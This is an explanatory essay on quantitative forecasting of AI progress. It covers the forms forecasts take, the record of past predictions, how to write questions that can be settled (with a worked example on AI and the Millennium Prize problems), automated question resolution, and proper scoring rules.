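# Quantitative forecasts of AI progress: how questions are written, how past forecasts fared, and what running them continuously would take

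## What makes a forecast about AI quantitative and falsifiable?

AI forecasting is predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and when. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to plan. A forecast is quantitative if it includes a number, and falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it.

A quantitative, falsifiable forecast about AI needs a quantity, a date and a probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that some AI system will answer at least 90% of the questions on a named logic test correctly before 1 January 2028. "Machines will soon reason" is neither quantitative nor falsifiable, because there is no agreed definition of reasoning, "soon" sets no deadline, and the speaker gives no probability.

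Most real predictions fall between the two. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collected old predictions about 2025 and checked them. Elon Musk had said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" the next year. Taylor could only rate this "mostly false", because AI systems were strong at some tasks and weak at others. Another forecaster had expected a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. The best score was 37.2%, so that forecast could be marked false without any judgement call.

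A numerical forecast is still hard to falsify if its range is too wide. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, said in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years" (Muehlhauser 2016), a range so wide that hardly anything could have proved him wrong within a lifetime.

Probabilities make a single forecast harder to falsify. One forecaster on Taylor's list gave a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's "o" series would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, but the forecast also implied a 40% chance of that outcome, so the miss is only weak evidence against the forecaster. Researchers therefore judge forecasters over many questions, using a scoring rule that compares the stated probabilities with the outcomes. If events to which a forecaster gives 60% happen only a fifth of the time, the forecaster is overconfident.

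### Four forms of forecast

The simplest quantitative forecast is a probability, from 0% to 100%, that the answer to a yes/no question will be yes. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at AI conferences how likely it was that OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2 (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019).

A single-number forecast of a quantity doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In the same survey, the median estimates were that AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for and would be able to do 60% ten years later. Respondents gave only point estimates, so nobody can tell whether 45% after ten years would have surprised them. A probability distribution shows this uncertainty by giving the probability of different ranges of values. For the best score on Humanity's Last Exam at the end of 2025, someone might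 have put a 10% chance on less than 20, a 50% chance on less than 30 and a 90% chance on less than 50. The actual score of 37.2 would have been above their median of 30 but well inside their range of 20 to 50.

A distribution over a date works the same way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI systems could do 90% of paid human tasks. The median answers were 10, 25 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, which gives a probability for every year in between. A gamma curve with shape 3 and scale 9.35 years passes within four months of all three median answers. It implies about a 22% chance that such systems arrive within 15 years, although no one was asked about 15 years.

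The last form is a conditional probability, the probability of one event if another happens. The forecasting website Metaculus builds these from two yes/no questions, a parent and a child. The parent might be whether the United States will require a licence to train the largest AI models before 2028, and the child whether any system will pass 90% on a certain mathematics test before 2029. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent comes out yes and another if it comes out no. Only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored, so if no licence law passes, Metaculus annuls the "if yes" forecast.

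People often mistake scenarios and targets for forecasts. A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. Its writers may think it more plausible than any other single story and still think it unlikely as a whole. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full. The scenario *AI 2027* has a year in its title, but Taylor records that its writers' rough median for an AI that could outdo the best company engineers at coding was 2028. A target is what an organisation means to achieve. McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade, according to a later account by the roboticist Hans Moravec that Muehlhauser quotes. The project missed the goal, but that counts as a failed forecast only if McCarthy also thought success likely.

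### What the numbers measure

Many AI forecasts are about benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters usually predict the state-of-the-art score, which is the highest that any system has reached by a given date, rather than the score of a particular model.

Benchmarks saturate over time, meaning that scores get so near the maximum that they no longer separate the systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by its standard error. The standard error is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce on a test of that size. The index is close to 1 when the top models are indistinguishable. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, the error term uses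 the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 400 questions counts as if it had only 20. On such a test, top and fifth scores of 95% and 92% give an index of 0.86, and 95% and 75% give 0.03.

Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high. That count depends on how far the formula discounts the size of the test. When the researchers changed the discount, more than three quarters of the benchmarks moved to a different class, though their ranking barely changed. The index also rises when models' scores bunch together at any level, so a benchmark on which five models all score about 30% can look saturated too; the researchers prefer to call that stagnation. About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated by this measure, so a forecast of a score three years ahead may be about a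 test that is no longer informative by then.

Many forecasters now use a measure called the time horizon, partly because it has no fixed maximum, while percentages end at 100. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. It runs the AI system six times on each task, then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon, which is shorter, is where it crosses 80%.

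The name "time horizon" is misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but that is how long the tasks take human experts, and AI systems are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so the figure is weak evidence about other work.

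In practice, there is also a limit to the time horizons that can be measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. A forecast of a 100-hour time horizon can therefore be checked only if someone builds the tasks to measure it.

### Who makes the forecasts

Domain experts work on AI themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 published researchers in October 2023. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, so they bring skill at forecasting rather than knowledge of AI. Open platforms let anyone enter a forecast, and one of them, Metaculus, publishes the median, with more weight on recent entries. In prediction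 markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Trend models extend a measured series into the future, as when METR fits an exponential curve to past time horizons. Researchers now also ask AI systems for probabilities.

### Why the field began to keep score

The first AI researchers made predictions freely. Herbert Simon, co-author of some of the earliest AI programs, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978, and by 1970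 he had moved his guess to 1994, give or take ten years.

Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that some of the most quoted lines exaggerate the optimism. In his 1960 text, Simon went on to say that people would keep an advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services. The boldest line, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot. Darrach attributed it to Minsky, who denied saying it, and the article is unreliable in other ways (it calls Alan Turing "Ronald").

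In 1961 Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs was sceptical and replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The last group was right, but nobody had recorded how confident any of the respondents were.

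By 2018 the research project AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, a count that *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to assess how good such predictions were, using a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950 that two researchers had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the median for a group of experts, and the year the predictor had given a 50% chance, if there was one. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about AI slightly below or above human level.

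Armstrong and Sotala then looked at how far ahead each predicted date was. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. Experts and non-experts alike often placed human-level AI about twenty years away, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing.

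The comparison between experts and others rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) pointed out that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person had argued, with "expert authority" as one of eight options, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated with people sorted by what they do. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates for the same four groups, using a cleaned version of the data. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, that version excludes duplicates and survey summaries and was cut to 65 predictions.

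| Group | Share of predictions 10–25 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Number since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 2033 | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 2051 | 16 |
| Futurists | 47% | 2031 | 6 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 2101 | 6 |

The groups differed by decades, although with six people in a group, one or two answers can shift the median a long way. The table cannot show who knew more. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it and to say publicly that they expect it soon. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than voluntary statements.

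Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argued that the broader verdict on experts still holds because they disagree widely, many past predictions failed, and it is very hard to become good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Experts develop sound judgement when they soon learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts a date twenty years away must wait twenty years to find out. Forecasters get feedback while they can still use it if they give probabilities for questions that resolve within months or a few years.

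## How is a question about AI written so that it can be settled?

Resolving a forecasting question means declaring its outcome. The question's writer sets the written rules for this, called resolution criteria, before anyone forecasts. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. If two careful people read the criteria differently, one will probably get an undeserved bad score, and the site's combined forecast will mix answers to two different questions.

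### The parts of a question

In the last weeks of 2024, the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, opened a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. One question was about the best score by 31 December 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real Python projects. The score is the percentage of problems solved, which can depend on whether an AI system makes one attempt at each problem or several. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) accepted only single attempts, reasoning that programmers at work usually can't check their fixes against the hidden tests that decide the score. This rule excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for its o3 model, which was the best of five attempts.

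A threshold needs a rule for results that land exactly on it, since "at least 90%" and "more than 90%" are different questions. The same survey included a question about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks. A matching market on the play-money site Manifold, reproduced in Mantic's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, splits possible scores into ranges such as 0.8–1.0 and 1.0–1.2 and puts a score of exactly 1.0 in the higher range.

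A deadline needs a year, a time zone and usually a start date. Without a start date, it is unclear whether an earlier event counts. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The question's writer did not know that Facebook had already added one, so Metaculus had to resolve the question as ambiguous.

The criteria should also name a source that will exist when the question is due. The forecasting company FutureSearch warns its question writers against phrases like "according to a report by Gartner, McKinsey or similar", because nobody knows whether such a report will appear or which figure it will give. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), which gives this advice, describes regular publications as much safer.

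The hardest part of writing a question about AI is often deciding which systems count. For RE-Bench, the survey's organisers allowed any tools and any number of attempts, as long as the total cost was less than paying human experts. The best score at the time, 0.61, came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made 128 half-hour attempts at each task for about $1,300, with only the best attempt counted. Eight hours of a median expert's work cost about $1,500 and scored 0.66. A spending limit like this only works if someone publishes what the AI system cost to run. The organisers had to estimate that cost for o3 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and they marked its score of 24% as unconfirmed.

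AI companies also test systems that they have not released, so question writers must specify whether such systems count and whose measurements they will accept. The 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's own tests, but the survey's organisers settled the question with tests by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was 18.7%, so anyone who projected forward from 24% started too high.

Finally, a question's source can disappear or prove inadequate. By default, Metaculus staff replace it with the closest equivalent they can find. The question's writer can override this by stating that the question will instead resolve as ambiguous, or that only the named publisher's figures count.

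Ideally, the person who applies these rules has nothing to gain from the result. Eli Lifland was in charge of resolving the 2025 survey and chose how to score it, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard, as he explains in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check for vague wording with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew every fact about the future could answer it without asking the writer what it meant. "Will AI write a good novel before 2030?" fails, because a clairvoyant would still have to ask what the writer means by "good". "Will a novel whose publisher credits an AI system as its only author reach the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list before 2030?" passes.

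A less obvious mistake is to ask what could happen. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when various tasks would be "feasible" for AI (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). A task was feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, if it chose to. This definition sensibly separates what AI can do from what companies bother to build, but a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen does not necessarily know what a lab would have managed if it had tried. A public demonstration shows that a task is feasible, though it may have become so years earlier. Without a demonstration, the question stays open.

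A question can pass the test and still be impossible to settle, because the people who settle it, unlike a clairvoyant, may be unable to find out what happened. "Will any company train a model above a certain size in secret before 2028?" has a definite answer. A leak could establish that the answer is yes, but hardly anything could establish that it is no. Metaculus annuls a question if the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them, and resolves it as ambiguous if nobody can establish the facts. It does not score forecasts in either case.

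### A worked example

In January 2026, someone might have wanted to turn the claim that AI will soon do research mathematics into a question about that year. The events of 2026 show where each draft of that question would have failed.

The question "Will AI do research mathematics by 31 December 2026?" sets a date but does not distinguish research from a hard exercise. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra tried to make that distinction in January 2026. She gave about a 20% chance that by the end of the year AI could write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and she was ready to say that the milestone had been reached. Several people then told her that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper on their own. In *Hurtling through 2026*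 (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she calls the outcome ambiguous because her criterion required a paper, though she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics.

The question *Will AI solve a Millennium Prize problem by 31 December 2026?* replaces "research mathematics" with a fixed list. Bosse and colleagues recommend picking one specific indicator like this to stand for the larger thing. For a war, they suggest asking whether either side will fire more than ten missiles within 24 hours. Grigori Perelman had already solved one of the seven Millennium problems, the Poincaré conjecture, so the question should be about the other six.

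The word "solve" is still ambiguous. It could mean winning the $1 million prize for a problem. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute considers a solution only after a recognised outlet has published it, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. A proof found in 2026 could not win before 2028, so a forecaster asked about an earlier date could answer "no" without knowing anything about AI. The wait can be much longer. According to MathWorld, Perelman posted his proof in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the prize in 2010.

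In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute withheld the prize because checking a proof by computer does not meet its rules, which also require mathematicians to understand the proof.

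*Will a journal publish an AI system's solution to one of the six problems by 31 December 2026?* This wording removes the two-year wait, and a careful writer would probably have chosen it in January. The Riemann proof still would not have counted. Alpöge posted it on his personal website in a formal programming language instead of writing a conventional paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

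*Will a computer-checked solution to one of the six problems be public by 31 December 2026?* This wording makes the question about the proof itself. Lean is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its language. People must still confirm that the statement proved is the famous problem and not an easier one that resembles it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean endorsed the Riemann proof, which is about 17 million lines of code, a day after the announcement.

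That draft no longer mentions AI, and adding it back requires deciding how to treat human help. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. OpenAI is the named author of a solution to another of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. But OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked on it together, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). Neither case would clearly count if the question were whether AI could solve a problem alone, but the Riemann proof would count if it were whether AI made an essential contribution.

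With the remaining gaps closed, the question might read:

> Will an AI system help settle one of the six Millennium Prize problems that were open on 1 January 2026? This resolves as yes if, during 2026 (UTC), someone makes public a complete proof or disproof in the language of the proof checker Lean. By 31 March 2027, the Lean Focused Research Organization or the Mathlib Initiative must confirm that Lean accepts it and that it settles the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute describes it. Whoever publishes it must credit an AI system with at least one step that the argument needs. Any amount of human help, computing power and money is allowed, and the AI system may be unreleased. The proof or disproof need not appear in a journal or win a prize. If neither organisation can give a verdict, a panel of three mathematicians, named when the question opens, will decide by the same rules. Otherwise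 this resolves as no.

The extra three months allow for a proof posted on New Year's Eve. Under these rules, the question would have resolved as yes on 21 November 2026. The wording benefits from hindsight. Its drawback is that a proof in ordinary mathematical prose would not count until someone had translated it into Lean, even if every specialist accepted it.

### How criteria fail

Writers often discover the gaps only when they come to grade. In January 2017 Miles Brundage, who researches AI policy, published a list of forecasts with probabilities, trying hard to make them falsifiable. A year later he graded them in Brundage (2018), *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, and found several that could have gone either way:

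- He had expected superhuman play at the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* but hadn't said whether an average or a best run would count. One system had already had a single run far above his threshold, but its developers could not reproduce it. He marked the forecast false.
- He had expected progress at the strategy game *StarCraft* through deep learning, and also that one of the top three programs in an annual contest would use it. The program in fourth place did. He could no longer tell whether the contest was a condition or an example, and marked the forecast false.
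- He had expected something "really impressive" in transfer learning, which means applying what a system learned on one task to another. He had listed signs that would be enough, such as a paper in *Nature*, but not what would rule it out. He marked it false on the advice of a specialist.

The most damaging omission in Brundage's forecasts was a limit on computing power. Three of the forecasts gave ranges for the best scores on a set of Atari games, and he marked all three true. The best median score, 434% of a professional game tester's, fell within his range of 300% to 500%, but it came from a system that used far more computing power than earlier ones. The best system with resources comparable to theirs reached 223%. Brundage's Brier score, the average squared gap between his probabilities and the outcomes, was 0.22. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% gets 0.25. If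 he had limited the computing power, all three forecasts would have been false and his score would have been 0.31.

Other questions fail because the source changes. The 2025 survey had four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rating system and dropped the persuasion category, so the question about persuasion never got an answer. The category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons survived in a different form. In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the question about it would resolve as ambiguous too. By the time Epoch AI reviewed the results, it had resolved as yes, because a later model seemed to meet the original description. That reading is reasonable, but the organisers had rejected it earlier, and their choice of reading determined whether forecasts on that question received a score.

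Benchmarks can change while a question is open, or nobody may run the full test. The RE-Bench question was about the "original 7" tasks, but the organisers settled it with a score of 1.13 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached on five of them. Epoch AI adds that two newer models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. The choice of tasks also affects the score, because some allow much higher scores than others. Using the survey's estimates of the maximum for each task, the highest possible average is 1.82 on all seven, but on five it ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing.

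The organisers first settled the question on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, at 66.3% and later revised the figure to 72.6%. The survey had told forecasters that people complete 72.4% of the tasks, so the revision would have changed the answer to a yes/no question about reaching the human level from no to yes. The comparison with people is also doubtful, because OSWorld's maintainers had changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks use live web data.

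The organisers had no trouble settling the question about SWE-bench Verified, but the score turned out to mean less than people had thought. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A forecaster can therefore predict the score correctly and still learn little about programming ability.

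Questions that stay open for years are especially likely to outlast the tests they rely on. Metaculus's question about the first "weakly general" AI system required a single system to pass several tests. One was a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, ended after 2019 without ever giving that award, so someone has to judge which other conversation test is equivalent.

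Rewriting the criteria while a question is open can be unfair to people who have already forecast. Metaculus staff are most willing to do it early, or when the new wording adds detail without changing the meaning much. Owners of personal markets can change criteria more freely. The creator of one market about 2026, which Mantic also reproduces, added that an AI treaty would need at least three signatories and legal force. In May they added that a stock market listing by SpaceX would count as one by Elon Musk's AI company xAI if the two merged.

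Mistakes in the background information do not affect how a question resolves, but they affect the forecasts. The survey's organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 35%. They did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. Their starting figure for AI companies' revenue was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December.

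### Precise questions and important ones

Every repair in the worked example made the question easier to settle and moved it further from the original claim, which was about research mathematics in general. Bosse and colleagues list clear resolution among the primary qualities of a good question for testing AI forecasters, and treat being interesting or useful for a decision as secondary.

Preferring tasks that are easy to specify can bias the picture of AI progress. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones for 2026 partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI systems. A clearly stated task that can be checked automatically makes a good forecasting question, but it is also useful for training a model. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback, whereas real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code, so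 a high score does not show that AI can automate the research.

Cotra also wrote questions closer to ordinary life, and they were harder to settle. One was whether an AI could organise a birthday party for about 20 children, from the invitations to the cake. In August 2026 she asked two AI models whether this had happened. One answered that it probably had, without anyone documenting it, and the other answered that it probably hadn't. Cotra leaned towards the second answer but called the outcome unclear.

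For the questions it considers most important, roughly the top 1% by potential impact, Metaculus names a person or group, called a Resolution Council, to judge the outcome. The wording can then stay closer to what people want to know, but forecasters must also predict how the council will interpret it. Another option is to ask several narrow questions about the same broad claim. For research mathematics, one might be about computer-checked proofs, another about papers that journals accept, and a third about how many working mathematicians use AI every week. If the answers diverge, readers can see that the broad claim holds in some respects but not others, which a single question could not show.

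### Automatic question writing and resolution

Writing and settling several questions takes more work than writing and settling one, and some people already leave part of this work to AI. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a blogger who opened markets on the predictions in an annual industry report said he would settle them by the report's own verdict. If there was none, he would give the exact wording to Anthropic's strongest model.

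FutureSearch has automated the whole process. In autumn 2025 its system started with 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue analyses of large American companies. An AI agent with web access used them to write 14,073 rough questions, and another agent gave each question precise criteria. Separate agents then graded every question on whether better research would improve a forecast, whether the wording was clear and whether an AI agent could settle it. The system kept only questions with the top grade on all three. Removing duplicates left 1,499, about one in nine of the rough questions.

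In January 2026, after the deadlines had passed, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro settled each question independently. They disagreed on 131 questions, and a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, gave a further opinion on those. An experienced human forecaster then settled a random 100 of the 1,499 questions by hand and found four errors by the system: one wrong "yes", one wrong "no", and two questions that it answered but should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system settles 4.9% of questions wrongly, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

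The human forecaster judged that three of the 100 questions should be annulled, which gives an estimate of 3.9% for the whole set. Bosse and colleagues note that this is lower than Metaculus's historical rate of about 8%. The comparison favours the machine, because all its questions ran for less than three months, and good criteria are harder to write for the more distant future. Other forecasters rated 149 of the questions and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

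Three questions needed annulling because the data to settle them was missing. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the named sources for the other two did not publish the required figures. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions on their own, because they tended to trust search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. They also did badly at establishing that something obscure had not happened. In one case, they wrongly took a lack of search results as evidence that the US Treasury had not added five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list.

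The questions covered 12 topics, none of which was AI. Questions about AI may well be harder for such a system, because current agents struggle with web pages that require clicking, searching or filling in forms, and many benchmark leaderboards work that way. Leaderboards also don't always show how many attempts a model had or what they cost, and which scores counted in the 2025 survey depended on those details.

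## How are forecasts about AI scored?

After a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. People who forecast AI mostly use the Brier score or the logarithmic score for yes/no questions, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for quantities and dates. Most recent papers define all three so that lower is better. Metaculus has published its logarithmic scores with higher as better, and a reader commenting on its statistics in 2023 mistook the better of two forecasts for the worse.

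### Yes/no questions

Let p be the probability that a forecaster gives to "yes", and let y be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. Then:

- Brier score = (p − y)²
- Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the answer is yes, and −ln(1 − p) if it is no

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69. Some papers, including *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025), add the squared errors for "yes" and "no". This doubles every Brier score, so always saying 50% gives 0.5.

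Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of "yes" is q but states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term. The term before it is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so an honest forecast gives the lowest expected score.

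Many intuitive scoring rules fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened, with higher scores being better. A forecaster who knows that a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by forecasting 17% but 0.80 by forecasting 5%. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is not strictly proper either, because a forecast of 51% scores the same as one of 99%.

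In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the Brier score to 1950 and the log score to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement, in 1956, of what makes a scoring rule proper. Good and McCarthy both later made loose predictions about AI.

### Two forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal

In a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

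| Forecast | Brier score, gold | Log score, gold | Brier score, no gold | Log score, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both groups did badly under either rule, but the experts' lead was larger under the log rule. Their Brier score was 12% lower than the superforecasters', and their log score was 35% lower. The gap between two log scores depends on the ratio of the probabilities, and the experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. That difference could matter to a government that would prepare for a one-in-12 chance but not for a one-in-43 chance.

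One question is not enough to show that the experts were better forecasters. If there had been no gold medal, the superforecasters would have scored better under both rules, though by a much smaller margin.

The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the log score has no upper limit. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% improves their log score by 0.009 if they are right and worsens it by 2.3 if they are wrong. A forecast of 0% for something that happens makes their average score infinite, so Metaculus only accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. In its notes on the scoring system, Metaculus says it chose the log score because it wants accurate forecasts of rare events with large consequences.

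The Brier score gives little credit for skill at forecasting rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly and says 50% on the rest, for an average score of about 0.125. Another knows only that the rare events have a 5% chance, but lowers its average on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster scores about 0.10 overall and looks clearly better. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the ranking depends partly on the choice of rule.

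The log score's weakness is that it depends heavily on correct resolutions. Paleka and colleagues calculate that if a fraction η of questions resolve the wrong way at random, and the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, forecasters improve their log scores by never going below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above 1 minus that, whatever they believe. At an error rate of 5%, about what Bosse and colleagues estimated for their automatic system, the limits are 9% and 91%. Both groups' Olympiad forecasts were outside these limits.

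### Quantities and dates

For a forecast of a quantity, let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to a result of x or less, and let y now be the actual result. Then:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the result y was at most x and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for the question "Will the result be at most x?" over every possible x.

The best score on Humanity's Last Exam at the end of 2025 was 37.2%. A forecaster who spread their probability evenly between 20 and 50 would get a CRPS of 2.7 percentage points. An even spread from 0 to 100, which expresses no knowledge, would get 10.0. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the distance from the result, so a forecast of 30 would get 7.2. The forecaster with the 20-to-50 range does better than that because they gave some probability to results near 37.

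The log score also works for quantities, where it depends only on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual result. A forecaster whose curve peaks just beside the result may therefore do no better than one whose curve peaks far away. Metaculus surveyed its users about which approach they preferred, found them fairly evenly split, and kept the log score.

### Forecasts that change over time

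Most platforms let people update their forecasts until a question closes, and average the score over time. Suppose a question is open for ten months and resolves as yes. A forecaster says 10% for six months, 40% for three and 90% for the last one. The Brier scores for those periods are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.01, and their time-weighted average is 0.60. Scoring only the final forecast would give 0.01.

Published records can differ solely because they use forecasts from different points in a question's life. In 2023, Metaculus's track record page showed a Brier score of 0.126 for its community prediction on all yes/no questions when set to score forecasts at all times. The default setting, which used the forecast at resolution, gave about 0.09.

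Averaging can also reward people for waiting. In many tournaments, a forecaster's average starts with their first forecast, so anyone who joins late, when the answer is clearer, gets a better score. Some organisers fill in the missing days with the group's average score, but latecomers still benefit as the group learns. Schuler and colleagues suggest scoring the missing days as if the forecaster had said 50%.

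They would also give later days more weight, because a mistake is less excusable once the evidence is available. If the weight rises steadily from month to month, the score in the example falls from 0.60 to 0.47. This weighting may be a good way to identify skilled forecasters, but it makes early errors count for less, and people who use AI forecasts to plan need the early ones to be right.

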